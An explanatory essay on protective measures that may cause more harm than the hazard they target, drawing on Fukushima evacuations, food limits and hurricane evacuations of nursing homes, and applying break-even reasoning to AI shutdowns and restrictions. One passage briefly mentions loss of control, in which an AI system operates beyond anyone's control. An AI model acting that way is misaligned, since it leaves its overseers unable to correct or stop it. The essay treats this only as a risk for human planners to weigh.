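# When protective measures do more harm than the hazard, and what this means for AI emergencies

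## What it means for a protective measure to do more harm than the hazard

A protective measure is an action taken to reduce the harm from a danger, such as an evacuation, a closure, a livestock cull or a precautionary shutdown of machinery. Every such measure has drawbacks, and in some emergencies the measure may have caused more deaths than the danger would have. Researchers have studied this possibility for nuclear accidents, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and outbreaks of animal disease, and it is now relevant to plans for emergencies involving artificial intelligence (AI).

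The evacuation around the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan is a well-documented case. An earthquake and tsunami struck the plant on 11 March 2011. That night the government ordered everyone within 3 km to leave, and the next day it extended the order to 20 km. Callen and McKenna, in *Saving Lives and Preventing Injuries from Unjustified Protective Actions*, count about 50 hospital and nursing-home patients who died during or shortly after the move, from causes such as hypothermia, dehydration, worsening illness and lack of medical support. They judge that the radiation dose would have been too low to kill any member of the public, even without protective action.

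People also died after evacuations outside the compulsory zone. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers 715 people admitted to five nursing homes in Minamisoma. All five homes evacuated without being ordered to, out of fear of radiation or because food, fuel and medicine were running short. Residents then died at 2.68 times the rate before the earthquake.

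### Terms

The hazard is the danger a measure targets, in this case radiation from the damaged reactors. The harm of the response is the death, illness, loss and later distrust that the measure itself causes. Researchers often estimate it through excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from an earlier period or a comparison group.

Averted harm is the harm the hazard would have done without the measure, minus the harm it did with the measure in place. The first quantity is counterfactual, so it can't be observed and has to be estimated from a model, a comparison group or an earlier disaster.

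Whether the Fukushima evacuation did more harm than the hazard depends on what radiation would have done to the same people had they stayed. *Fukushima Radiation Emergency*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that no one died from radiation exposure. Comparing that with the 50 patient deaths does not prove that the evacuation did more harm, because a successful evacuation would also result in no radiation deaths.

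A false alarm occurs when people act on a hazard that turns out to be absent or slight, and a missed alarm occurs when they fail to act on one that turns out to be serious. The same order can be a false alarm in one town and a sound warning in the next, because fallout lands unevenly. Setting a threshold for acting means accepting more of one error to get less of the other, and a simple break-even formula shows how to weigh the two.

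### Three separate claims

People who say a measure "did more harm than good" may mean that it caused harm, that it caused more harm than it prevented, or that it was the wrong decision given what people knew at the time, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Showing that the Fukushima evacuation itself caused harm requires a comparison with homes that did not evacuate. Nomura and colleagues had no such homes, so their figure of 2.68 mixes the effect of the move with the effects of an earthquake, a tsunami and a breakdown in supplies. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than …?*, included two homes in the city of Soma that did not evacuate. In Soma, the daily death rate among residents rose from about 0.04% before the disaster to 0.09% in the 90 days after it. In three of the evacuated Minamisoma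 homes, it rose from 0.03% to 0.24%. Some of the extra deaths would therefore have happened without the evacuation, but the evacuation appears to have caused most of them. A larger comparison of 1,215 care-home residents, cited in *Public health after a nuclear disaster*, also found that the initial evacuation was associated with 3.37 times the mortality of staying.

Judging whether the move caused more harm than it averted requires measuring both harms in the same unit. Counting deaths would mislead, because evacuation kills within weeks and radiation-induced cancer may kill decades later. Murakami and colleagues therefore used lost life expectancy. They estimated the loss from evacuation by comparing survival curves before and after the disaster, and the loss from radiation by applying cancer models based on survivors of the atomic bombings. They studied 191 residents and 184 staff and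 chose assumptions that would, if anything, make the evacuation look better.

| Source of loss | Life expectancy lost (person-days) |
|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation, including the shock of the disaster | 11,000 |
| Shock of the disaster alone, estimated from Soma | 880 |
| Radiation, if everyone had stayed 90 days longer | 27 |
| Radiation, if everyone had received 20 mSv in the first year | 1,100 |
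| Radiation, if everyone had received 100 mSv in the first year | 5,800 |

(The millisievert, mSv, is a unit of radiation dose. Natural background radiation gives a person in Japan about 2.2 mSv a year.)

The evacuation caused a loss of life expectancy several hundred times as large as the loss from radiation that it prevented. About 26 of the 27 days saved went to the staff, who were younger and had more years in which to develop cancer, while the measured losses fell on the residents.

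Murakami and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this calculation. They could not quantify what else would have happened to residents who stayed, or the toll of a slower, better-prepared evacuation in June. Staying had its own risks. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals under orders to shelter that ran out of staff and supplies and had to leave in a hurry anyway. The figures show that the move did far more harm than the radiation would have. To conclude that it did more harm than staying, one must also assume that a home short of drugs and carers would have been less deadly than the journey, which is plausible but which nobody has measured.

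It is harder to judge whether the evacuation as a whole did more harm than it prevented. Callen and McKenna attribute more than 250 deaths among the elderly to it. They distrust the common figure of over 1,000 because it rests on deaths that municipal offices certified as disaster-related, and before-and-after death rates do not support it. Matsumoto and colleagues note that the certificate is a legal category, that committees sometimes grant it without medical evaluation, and that it may also miss deaths because families have to apply. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, estimates in *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident* (2020) that evacuation averted doses of up to about 40 mSv in adults and up to about 500 milligrays to the thyroids of infants. Callen and McKenna reply that iodine tablets, if taken in time, could have averted the thyroid doses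 without moving anyone.

UN scientists said the evacuation helped prevent rising cancer rates, according to Reuters' *U.N. scientists draft report on Fukushima fallout* (2013). The size of that benefit depends on the risk assigned to low doses. The usual assumption is that risk rises in proportion to dose with no safe threshold, at about 5% fatal cancers per sievert (1,000 mSv), so 40 mSv would cause two deaths per 1,000 people. In *Making ICRP Recommendations 'Fit For Purpose' for the Response to a Nuclear …*, Callen-Kovtunova and McKenna compare the corresponding figure for 20 mSv, one death per 1,000, with 15 early deaths per 1,000 displaced people in the general population and 30 per 1,000 in long-term care. The displacement estimates are preliminary and pool many kinds of disaster. Applied to the 140,000 or so people displaced at Fukushima, the general rate would imply about 2,100 deaths,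 far more than the earlier paper counted. The case that evacuation did net harm is therefore strong for frail old people and much less settled for everyone else.

None of this settles whether the decision was wrong, which can be judged either by what officials and care-home managers could have known in March 2011 or by how things turned out. Murakami and colleagues expressly decline to call the homes' decision inappropriate, because the state of the reactors, the radiation levels and the medical supplies were all unclear and people feared that matters would get worse. The fear had some basis, since modelling by Shogo Takahara of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, reported by Matsumoto and colleagues, showed that a large release could expose people within 30 km to more than 100 mSv. Callen and McKenna are more critical, mainly of the planners. They think even the most severe release that could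 reasonably be expected would endanger health mostly within the first few kilometres, where about 6,000 people lived. They sketch a strategy that would have displaced about 18,000 people, with the evacuation boundary drawn around hospitals where necessary. Nobody had prepared such a strategy, and it would have been hard to improvise one in a night.

A badly executed evacuation is different from an unjustified one. Callen and McKenna note that staff moved elderly patients safely at Fukushima when medical support came with them, and that 60 evacuations in the United States, involving 15 million people, led to only five deaths during the moves (though hurricane evacuations have gone much worse). The Minamisoma homes only partly support this distinction. Three of them left without government help for places that were not ready, where residents slept on floor mattresses and medical supplies stopped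 for three days. A home with its own medical service, suitable vehicles and government support saw no rise in mortality. But another home had similar vehicles and support, and its death rate almost quadrupled; its president thought that its frailer residents had borne a heavier burden. The home that did well had six deaths after the earthquake, a number small enough that chance may explain some of the contrast. The distinction still matters for the next emergency, because ambulances and a ward that is ready to receive patients can remedy bad execution, but the remedy for an unjustified evacuation is to stay.

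### Routes of harm

Carrying out a protective measure can itself cause harm. *Should the current radiation protection paradigm and its recommendations be modified …?* (Mc Laughlin, 2024) cites an estimate of about 60 deaths per 1,000 elderly people evacuated without medical and other essential support.

A protective measure can also take away a service or livelihood that people depend on. Callen and McKenna report that among elderly people the disaster displaced from hospitals and nursing homes, monthly deaths rose from about 1% to 2–3% for the first few months, which amounted to about 200 deaths in a year. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Sweden capped radioactive caesium in reindeer meat at 300 becquerels per kilogram, then raised the cap fivefold a year later. Mc Laughlin writes that by then the limit had seriously damaged the economy, culture and mental health of the Sámi, the indigenous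 people who herd the reindeer. A former head of the Swedish radiation authority later called the limit far too low.

Substitution is a less visible way for a protective measure to do harm. People who avoid one risk take up another, which may be worse. Medical workers in Fukushima discouraged people from gathering wild mushrooms in the mountains, and *Public health after a nuclear disaster* warns that old people who give up such outings may be harmed by the lack of exercise long before a small dose of radiation could affect them. Mc Laughlin makes a similar point about Japanese consumers who give up seafood for less healthy food.

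The last way a protective measure can do harm is by reducing public trust. Before the accident, the limit on public exposure was 1 mSv a year; during it, the authorities used a limit of 20. Callen and McKenna report that people concluded they were getting less protection in the emergency than before it. Excess caution may also reduce trust. The plant's operator releases treated water with tritium at one fortieth of the national safety standard, and Mc Laughlin suggests that the public may infer from this that the standard itself was unsafe. Distrust is generally much harder to measure than deaths in a nursing home.

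### The justification rule

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) has a rule, called justification, that any decision changing people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". Public Health England's *Advice for Radiation Emergencies 2019* (2019) applies the same test to protection strategies in emergencies.

The rule was in force in March 2011 and did not prevent the deaths. One reason is that the guidance paired it with dose levels that were easier to apply. ICRP advised planners to set a reference level between 20 and 100 mSv, and said that a dose rising towards 100 mSv would almost always justify protective measures. Japan used the bottom of this range, 20 mSv in a year, as its criterion for later evacuations. Callen and McKenna object that ICRP derived these levels without considering the harm of the actions they would trigger, and that its message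 to Japan ten days into the accident did not mention justification. The figures from Minamisoma support the objection, since the hurried evacuation there reduced life expectancy more than 100 mSv would have.

Christopher Clement of ICRP replied to Callen-Kovtunova and McKenna that it can be hard to know what dose a measure would avert when a decision is due. He is right, and this makes the rule harder to apply on the spot. The harm of moving a bedridden patient is much easier to estimate in advance than the size of a release. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* asks decision-makers to settle their approach to vulnerable people before an accident, because weighing good against harm during one can become chaotic.

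### AI counterparts and the kinds of evidence

Companies and governments that face a faulty or dangerous AI system have a similar range of measures. A restriction narrows what the system may do or who may use it. A rollback replaces it with an earlier version. A shutdown switches it off, while a withdrawal removes users' access to it. A moratorium is a temporary general ban on developing or deploying a class of systems. In a graduated response, operators try the milder measures before a full shutdown.

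Protective measures in AI emergencies can cause harm in the same ways. Suppose a clinic sorts urgent cases with an AI system and the supplier switches it off overnight. Patients wait longer, some staff turn to a worse tool, and the clinic may take the supplier's next warning less seriously. A fallback, meaning a prepared way to keep the service running without the system, would protect the clinic's patients as a prepared ward protects evacuees. However, the hazards can be far more serious. In a loss of control, an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The harm could affect a whole society and be permanent, so failing to respond to a real emergency might leave no chance to do better next time.

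Several kinds of evidence bear on these trade-offs. Decision theory can show how probable a hazard must be to justify acting, but only after someone has estimated the harm from both the hazard and the measure. Studies that compare evacuated patients with similar patients who stayed can establish that a move killed people, but they rarely show what the hazard would have done at full strength. Natural experiments, in which chance or geography subjects one group to a closure or false alarm and spares another, come closest to isolating the effect of the measure. Reconstructions of single emergencies can establish what officials knew and when, which is necessary for judging their decisions. Psychological experiments can explain why officials might overreact, without proving that they did so in a particular case. For AI, the direct evidence consists mostly of withdrawals of systems that people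 were using. Emergency plans and proposals for a moratorium show what governments and companies intend, but their costs mostly have to be inferred from other fields.

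## How to weigh a protective measure against the hazard

A protective measure is worth taking if the harm it can be expected to avert is greater than the harm it does. The expected averted harm depends on the probability p that the hazard is real, the loss L that it would cause if nobody acted, and the share e of that loss that the measure would avert. The cost of the response, C, is all the harm that the measure itself does, whether or not the hazard turns out to be real. The rule is to act when

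p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even probability, C / (e × L). If the hazard is less likely than that, the measure does more harm than good on average.

Suppose that hospitals use an AI model to decide which patients need urgent care, and its supplier suspects a fault that makes the model overlook some of them. (All figures here are invented.) If the fault is real and nobody acts, it will cause 1,000 serious harms, meaning deaths or comparable injuries. A full shutdown would prevent 60% of these harms but cause 20 others, because patients would wait longer. The remaining 40% would still occur because some patients would be harmed before the shutdown and some hospitals would switch to a tool with the same weakness. The shutdown therefore breaks even when the probability that the fault is real is 20 / (0.6 × 1,000), or about 3.3%.

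The supplier could instead bar the model from the riskiest cases, such as chest pain, and leave it running for the others. This partial restriction would cause 4 serious harms and avert 40% of the loss, so it breaks even at 1%.

| Probability of a real fault | Net harms averted by full shutdown | Net harms averted by partial restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −14 | 0 |
| 3% | −2 | 8 |
| 5% | 10 | 16 |
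| 8% | 28 | 28 |
| 10% | 40 | 36 |

At a probability of 5%, the shutdown passes its break-even test but is still the wrong choice, because the restriction does better. The shutdown averts 20% more of the loss than the restriction but causes 16 more harms, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 16 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 8%. Comparing a drastic measure only with doing nothing can make it look better than it is.

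### Waiting for information

The supplier may be able to spend a day testing the model on old patient records before deciding. Suppose the test flags 90% of faulty models but also 10% of sound ones. If the probability of a fault starts at 5%, a flag raises it to 32%, and the supplier should shut the model down. A clear result lowers it to 0.6%, which is too low to justify even restricting the model. If the delay did no harm, testing first would avert 24.2 harms on average, compared with 16 for restricting the model immediately.

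The test is valuable only because it can change the decision. If the probability stayed between 1% and 8% whatever the result, the supplier would restrict the model anyway and gain nothing by testing.

Delay usually does some harm, though. If waiting a day meant that a shutdown averted only 40% of the loss, testing first would be slightly worse than an immediate restriction. It would be better to restrict the model during the test. If the day's restriction caused 1 unit of harm and slowed the damage enough for a later shutdown to avert 50% of the loss, the combined plan would be better than either the restriction or the test alone. This is the basic argument for a graduated response.

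Whether the supplier can reverse a measure matters for the same reason. A supplier that shuts the model down during the test can switch it back on after a clear result, so a false alarm causes only one day of harm. This plan is good if a day's shutdown causes 5 harms, but if it causes 10 because hospitals are least prepared in the first hours, the plan is slightly worse than the simple restriction.

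| Plan, if the probability of a fault is 5% | Net harms averted |
|---|---|
| Shut down until a fix is ready | 10 |
| Restrict until a fix is ready | 16 |
| Test for a day, if delay does no harm | 24.2 |
| Test for a day, if a later shutdown averts only 40% | 15.2 |
| Restrict during the test | 18.7 |
| Shut down during the test, at 5 harms a day | 19.9 |
| Shut down during the test, at 10 harms a day | 15.6 |

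A slaughtered herd can't be brought back, so a cull needs stronger evidence at the outset than a measure that can be reversed. If the hazard itself could do irreversible harm, weaker evidence can justify acting, because there may be nothing left to protect by the time stronger evidence arrives.

How long it is safe to wait depends on how fast the hazard develops. At Fukushima, according to Scientific American, at least 14 hours passed between the loss of power to the cooling pumps and a meltdown. That is enough time to find some ambulances, whereas a release of toxic gas may leave people only minutes. If a hazard is growing, waiting increases the loss and may also reduce the share of it that a later measure can prevent. If the number of patients exposed to the faulty model doubled every day, a week-long test would be of little use.

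Waiting will not resolve every disagreement. *Radiation and Rational Deliberation* (2015) distinguishes between missing information about the situation, gaps in the science, and conflicts between values that have no common scale. News from the plant can supply missing information within hours. Research may close gaps in the science, though rarely during an emergency. But if a small cancer risk and the loss of one's home have no common scale, even complete knowledge of the facts would not show which is worse. The paper reports that experts agree mass evacuation is justified above about 500 mSv in a year and unjustified below 10 mSv, but argues that there may be no single right answer between those doses.

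This is a difficulty for the break-even rule, which needs every harm in one unit. The difficulty is smaller when the measure and the hazard both kill people, as in Minamisoma, than when the measure deprives people of their homes or livelihoods. Officials have to decide in either case, and any decision implies an exchange rate between the harms. If they write the rate down, other people can at least dispute it.

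### Duration, and who bears the harm

A measure that was worthwhile on the first day may not be a month later. Oka (2020), in *Appraisal of the Measures to Avert Health Risks*, calculated what Japan's food bans and clean-up work after the Fukushima accident cost for each year of life they saved. For the ban on contaminated vegetables, the cost per life-year was 8 million yen in March 2011 (about $100,000 at the time), 51 million in April and 100 million in May. It rose because each tonne thrown away prevented much less harm, not because the ban had become more expensive to run. Radioactive caesium in the vegetables had fallen from an average of 4,000 becquerels per kilogram to 180.

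The opposite pattern is also possible, as when farmers washed the bark of persimmon trees once and the benefit lasted for years. Oka puts the cost at 180 million yen per life-year if one counts only the first two years of benefit, and 37 million if one counts nineteen. A measure with a single upfront cost may therefore look wasteful to anyone who judges it early. In the hospital example, C is really a rate of harm per day, which may rise as staff tire and backlogs grow, or fall as staff find other ways to work. Because a measure that does harm every day may still look wise long after it has stopped being so, the supplier should repeat the calculation regularly.

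The total also doesn't show who is harmed. In the Minamisoma nursing homes, the staff gained and the residents lost. Even when everyone in a group faces the same risk, most of them may gain nothing from a measure. *Radiation and Rational Deliberation* considers a rise in exposure from 1 to 10 mSv, which on the usual assumptions adds 0.045 percentage points to a lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 25%. If 10,000 people evacuated to avoid the extra exposure, four or five of them would escape a fatal cancer. (The paper gives 45, an arithmetic error.) The others would only have their lives disrupted. Seat belts also do nothing for most of the people who wear them, but wearing one is so little trouble that a tiny chance of benefit justifies it.

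The same paper applies this reasoning to Tokyo, where radiation on 15 March 2011 reached about 15 times its normal level and several governments advised their citizens to consider leaving. A year at that level would have given a dose of about 7 mSv, less than a chest CT scan. The paper concludes that leaving in a hurry was irrational. This seems too harsh on people deciding in mid-March. The measured dose was tiny, but the hazard included the chance that the reactors would get worse, which a radiation meter could not measure.

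### Risk-risk tradeoffs

Protective measures often increase other risks. *Risk Versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) uses "target risk" for the danger a measure is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger it increases. Choosing between them is a "risk-risk tradeoff". The book's case studies include hormone therapy for menopause, the licensing of elderly drivers and fuel economy in cars.

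Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether they are of the same type as the target risk and whether they affect the same people. Applied to a shutdown of the hospital model, the categories look like this:

| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset: staff switch to another tool, which also overlooks urgent cases | Risk substitution: patients deteriorate during longer waits |
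| **Other people** | Risk transfer: a neighbouring hospital takes the overflow, and its tired staff overlook urgent cases | Risk transformation: nurses leave the surgical wards to help, and patients there fall |

The categories are useful mainly as a checklist, because some harms are easy to miss. A supplier that watched only its own customers would miss both harms in the bottom row. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2017) gives a similar environmental example. After the United States stopped logging large areas of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl, buyers imported cellulose from less sustainable sources, such as Siberia and Brazilian eucalyptus plantations.

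Officials may know about such effects but be unable to weigh them. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs* notes that a US congressional appropriations subcommittee typically compares spending only among the programmes in its own jurisdiction, even if related programmes lie outside it. An AI regulator with no responsibility for hospitals might similarly be unable to weigh the effects on them when deciding whether to order a shutdown.

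An analyst can also count the same harm twice. In the worked example, the switch to an equally faulty tool has already reduced the share of the loss that the shutdown averts. Adding the harm from that switch to C would make the shutdown look worse than it is.

### The J-value

Many measures cost money rather than lives, so comparing them with a hazard requires a way to convert between money and lives. Philip Thomas, an engineer at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues introduced one in 2006, the J-value (J for judgement). *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value* (Thomas and Waddington, 2019) defines it as the actual cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend. If J is above 1, the money should not be spent.

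To find that maximum, they use a life-quality index, which Canadian researchers developed in the 1990s. Spackman (2009), in *Review of the J-value literature*, sets out the early version:

Q = G^q × X

G is average income, X is remaining life expectancy, and q measures how much people value income relative to time alive. Thomas and his colleagues derived q by assuming that people in a country already divide their time between work and leisure in the way that suits them best. If people spend a fraction w of their lives working, then q = w / (1 − w), so q is one seventh when w is one eighth.

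Spending on safety reduces income (G) and increases life expectancy (X). For small changes, Q stays the same when the percentage fall in income is 1/q times the percentage gain in life expectancy (seven times with these figures). Someone with 40 years left to live who would gain three months, or 0.6%, could therefore reasonably give up at most about 4.4% of their income every year. Later work by Thomas's group put q at 0.183 for the UK, which would lower the limit to about 3.4%.

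Thomas's group applied the method to relocation after nuclear accidents. In *J-value Guidance on Radiation Risk for Government, Media and Public*, Thomas estimates that the worst-affected people around Fukushima would have lost about three months of life expectancy if they had stayed for the six years it took radiation to decay to Japan's level for safe return. By this estimate, everyone else who relocated gained less than three months. For comparison, air pollution reduces the average Londoner's life expectancy by about four and a half months. Thomas concludes that nobody who relocated needed to.

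The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* (2017) reports that at Chernobyl, where doses were much higher, the method supported relocating people who would otherwise have lost nine months or more of life expectancy. That would have meant moving 31,000 people, or 72,000 if whole communities left whenever 5% of their residents stood to lose that much. The authorities moved about 335,000. Two other teams in the same project, using different methods, also found that large-scale relocation was rarely the best policy.

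These results bear on whether people should have stayed away for years, a decision the government could revisit as measurements came in. They do not show that it was wrong to order people out on the night of 11 March, because the researchers calculated them using doses that nobody knew in the first days.

Spackman, an economist who reviewed the method for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, called it "too simplistic". Governments usually value safety by asking people how much they would pay to reduce a risk or, in the United States, by looking at the extra wages that dangerous jobs command. Spackman argues that deriving the value of preventing a death from working hours requires much stronger assumptions about how people think and behave than these approaches do. Thomas and Waddington reply that the official British figure comes from a 1997 survey of 167 people, and that the surveyors'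 own data show that their method of interpreting the answers is invalid.

Both sides have a point, but their dispute may matter less for Fukushima than its tone suggests. With no discounting of the future, the J-value method values preventing an average death at about three times the £1.22 million that the UK transport department then used. Thomas also estimates that a fatal radiation cancer takes away half as much life expectancy as a fatal car crash, which brings the J-value figure for such a cancer to roughly £1.8 million. The Health and Safety Executive conventionally doubled the standard figure for cancer, giving about £2.4 million. A gap of that size would change the conclusion only for measures with a J-value close to 1. Oka, who doesn't use the J-value, also estimates that most of the Fukushima measures studied cost more than 100 million yen per life-year.

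A different objection, made by Jones-Lee and Chilton (2017) in *Valuing safety*, is that life expectancy is too narrow a measure of benefit. Thomas and Waddington quote one of their examples. A 40-year-old in Britain has about a 14 in 10,000 chance of dying in the coming year, and at 80 the yearly chance would be about 660 in 10,000. Halving the risk at 80 would add about six times as much to the 40-year-old's life expectancy as halving it now, but some people would presumably prefer the protection now. Thomas and Waddington answer that the reduction at 80 is far larger and would cost far more, so the J-value could still favour acting now. That is true, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, because if the two measures cost the same, the J-value would favour the later one regardless of what the person wanted.

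Thomas and Waddington also say that data from many countries validate the method. Their *Validating the J-value safety assessment tool* (2017) tests it against the relationship between national income and life expectancy, and finds a match if the net discount rate is zero, but not at higher rates. This is some evidence that the index describes how societies trade income for longer life, but weak evidence about what a particular town should spend to avoid a particular dose.

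The J-value also leaves out goods that don't lengthen life, such as peace of mind for those who leave and the comforts of home for those who stay. In a separate paper, Murakami and coauthors defend the Fukushima evacuation order as a balance between an unacceptable radiation risk and people's freedom to enjoy the benefits of home. They regard a resident's decision to return as a sign that the benefits outweigh the risk for that person. This approach lets the people affected weigh more of the benefits and risks themselves, which is easier when they are deciding whether to go home than when a reactor is failing.

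### Whether the calculation is biased against acting

The harm a response causes is usually easier to measure than the harm it averts. Hospitals can count patients who died on a bus, and firms can add up lost sales, but no one can directly count averted deaths. An analyst who includes only well-documented harms will therefore tend to count most of C and too little of L. In the hospital example, an analyst who found evidence for only half of the 1,000 harms would put the break-even point for a shutdown at 6.7% instead of 3.3%. At a probability of 5%, the analyst would reject a shutdown that was better than doing nothing.

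Environmentalists had a related worry in the 1990s. According to Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, they thought that putting risk analysis at the centre of the US Environmental Protection Agency's work held back regulation. Carol Browner, the agency's head, removed risk from its list of guiding principles, reportedly at the request of environmental leaders. Looking only for harmful side effects would be lopsided, because protective measures can have beneficial ones too. For example, a hospital that practises working without its AI model will cope better with the next power cut.

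However, leaving C out of the calculation doesn't correct the bias, because it amounts to setting C at zero, as the dose levels recommended for Fukushima in effect did. C is also not always the easier side to see. Patients who die at home because a service closed may never be counted, and officials who expect more blame for a missed alarm than for a false one have little reason to look for them. Sometimes nobody measures either side. When Japan tightened its limits on caesium in food in 2012, Oka writes, the government investigated neither how far the new limits would reduce health risks nor what they would cost.

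A better remedy is to give both sides as ranges, including harms that are hard to document, and to solve the formula for whichever quantity is most uncertain. If the supplier put the probability of a fault at 1%, a full shutdown would be better than doing nothing only if the loss exceeded 20 / (0.01 × 0.6), or about 3,300 serious harms. People who can't estimate the loss may still be able to judge whether it could plausibly be that large. This works only if they can set some upper limit on the loss, which is much harder for the most extreme AI risks.

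## Nursing homes and hospitals evacuated ahead of hurricanes

The Fukushima studies could not show what would have happened to the evacuated residents if they had stayed. Hurricanes on the US Gulf coast offer a better test, because each storm threatens many nursing homes at once, and some evacuate while others shelter in place.

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, officials counted 78 deaths in Louisiana nursing homes, and emergency agencies began to require every home at risk to evacuate before landfall. Thirty homes evacuated before Katrina, 72 before Rita less than a month later, and 119 before Gustav in 2008. Hyer and Dosa (2017), who had studied such storms for more than a decade, told a US Senate committee that evacuating had been more dangerous overall than staying.

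### Separating the move from the storm

Simply comparing residents who left with residents who stayed would be misleading. Homes that evacuate tend to be nearest the storm or on the lowest ground, so their residents may return to damaged buildings and closed clinics, and die from those conditions rather than from the journey. This would make evacuation look more dangerous than it is. The comparison could also understate the danger if managers with the frailest residents are the most reluctant to move them.

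*To Evacuate or Shelter in Place* (Dosa, Hyer and colleagues, 2012) compared deaths among 36,389 long-stay nursing home residents in the path of Katrina, Rita, Gustav or Ike with deaths at the same homes in the previous two years, when there was no hurricane. It found 277 extra deaths within 30 days of the storms and 579 within 90 days. These totals include both residents who evacuated and residents who stayed, so they don't isolate the effect of evacuation.

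To estimate that, the researchers used an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences a choice and affects the outcome only through that choice. They mainly used the distance between a home and the track that forecasters expected 48 hours before landfall. Hurricanes often stray from the forecast, so a home that evacuated because it was near the expected track may get the same weather as one that stayed because it was farther away. Which of the two homes evacuated is then nearly random.

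In its simplest form, the method compares homes near the forecast track with homes far from it:

effect of evacuating = difference in death rates / difference in evacuation rates

In an invented example, 90% of the near homes and 40% of the far homes evacuate, and 14% and 12.5% of their residents, respectively, die within 90 days. For every 100 residents, the forecast led to 50 more being evacuated and 1.5 more dying, so evacuation raised the risk of death by 1.5 / 0.5, or 3 percentage points. To estimate the actual effect, the researchers first predicted from the forecast whether each home would evacuate, then related deaths to that prediction, adjusting for the storm's actual path, its wind speed and the residents' health.

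The result depends on the assumption that the forecast affected deaths only through the decision to evacuate. But a frightening forecast also sends nurses and ambulance crews out of town. If that killed residents near the expected track, the method would wrongly attribute their deaths to evacuation. For three of the storms, the researchers also used each home's elevation as an instrument, but elevation could affect deaths directly because low ground floods. A statistical test of whether the instruments agreed with one another found no sign of a problem with the results for deaths, but it would miss a flaw that all the instruments shared. The result also applies only to homes whose decision a forecast could change, which excludes homes that always evacuate because everyone knows they will flood.

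### What evacuation added

| Storm | Deaths added within 90 days, per 100 residents (95% interval) | Hospitalisations added within 90 days, per 100 residents (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Katrina, 2005 | 5.3 (1.2 to 9.4) | 8.3 (2.4 to 14.2) |
| Rita, 2005 | 3.8 (0.5 to 7.1) | 5.1 (−0.4 to 10.6) |
| Gustav, 2008 | 2.7 (0.2 to 5.2) | 4.0 (−0.5 to 8.5) |
| Ike, 2008 | 3.4 (1.0 to 5.8) | 1.8 (−3.1 to 6.7) |

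(The intervals follow from the published standard errors.)

Evacuation added 2.7 percentage points to the risk of death in Gustav and 5.3 in Katrina. The paper's abstract confusingly says that evacuation raised the probability of death "from 2.7% to 5.3%", which reads as if the death rate doubled. The Senate testimony says "by 2.7-5.3%", which is right if the figures are read as percentage points. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals*, a later paper about Fukushima, repeats the abstract's version.

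All four estimates associate evacuation with more deaths, and each effect is about as large as that of having heart failure. But the intervals are wide, and Katrina's figure is the hardest to interpret because the storm wrecked the region's health system. Gustav is the clearest case. Forecasters gave it a 45% chance of coming ashore as a major hurricane, and more than 2 million people fled, but it weakened and did fairly little damage to buildings outside the rural coast. By then, 5,036 long-stay residents had left their nursing homes. An added risk of 2.7 percentage points would mean about 136 additional deaths among them, although the interval runs from fewer than 10 to about 260. Dosa, Hyer and colleagues suggest that if every home evacuates for every threat, evacuations for false alarms could eventually kill more residents than the storms do.

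### Which residents suffer most

Brown, Dosa and colleagues (2012) looked at Gustav again in *The Effects of Evacuation on Nursing Home Residents With Dementia*. They compared residents with and without severe dementia, in homes that evacuated and homes that stayed, over the storm year and the two years before it. Evacuation added 2.8 deaths per 100 residents with severe dementia within 30 days, and 3.9 within 90 days. Their model shows no clear effect for the other residents.

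Among residents with severe dementia in the homes that evacuated, 6.7% died within 30 days in 2008. Part of the increase from 2007 might have happened anyway, because the rate had already risen from 3.3% in 2006 to 4.9% in 2007 without a hurricane.

McKnight's, in *Hurricane evacuations greatly increase risk of death for nursing home dementia patients*, reported a 218% increase in deaths. That figure comes from the paper itself but appears to be a mistake. Adding 2.8 points to the average 30-day death rate of about 2.4% gives 5.2%, which is roughly 218% of the average, an increase of about 118%. The average also includes residents without dementia, who die at lower rates. The paper's estimate that evacuating everyone with severe dementia would have caused about 1,400 extra deaths can't be right either, since 2.8% of the 3,745 such residents in the data is about 105.

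The evidence is less clear for physically frail residents. Thomas, Dosa and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Forced Transitions on the Most Functionally Impaired Nursing Home Residents*, applied the instrumental variable method to 1,662 residents who needed help with almost everything, such as eating, dressing and getting out of bed. Evacuation ahead of Gustav led to 8 more hospitalisations per 100 of these residents. The central estimate for deaths was 6 more per 100 within 90 days, which is larger than the estimate for all residents, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. The lack of a statistically significant increase in deaths is therefore only weak evidence that the move was safe.

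Better evidence on the other side comes from assisted living, housing with personal care for people who are generally less ill than nursing-home residents. Hua, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Evacuation and Health Care Outcomes Among Assisted Living Residents*, studied 25,130 residents in Florida during Hurricane Irma in 2017, of whom 3,402 evacuated. They matched each evacuee with up to four residents who stayed but had a similar estimated chance of evacuating. Evacuees had 16% higher odds of visiting an emergency department within 30 days and 51% higher odds of a nursing-home visit. Hospitalisations and deaths did not differ significantly at 30 or 90 days.

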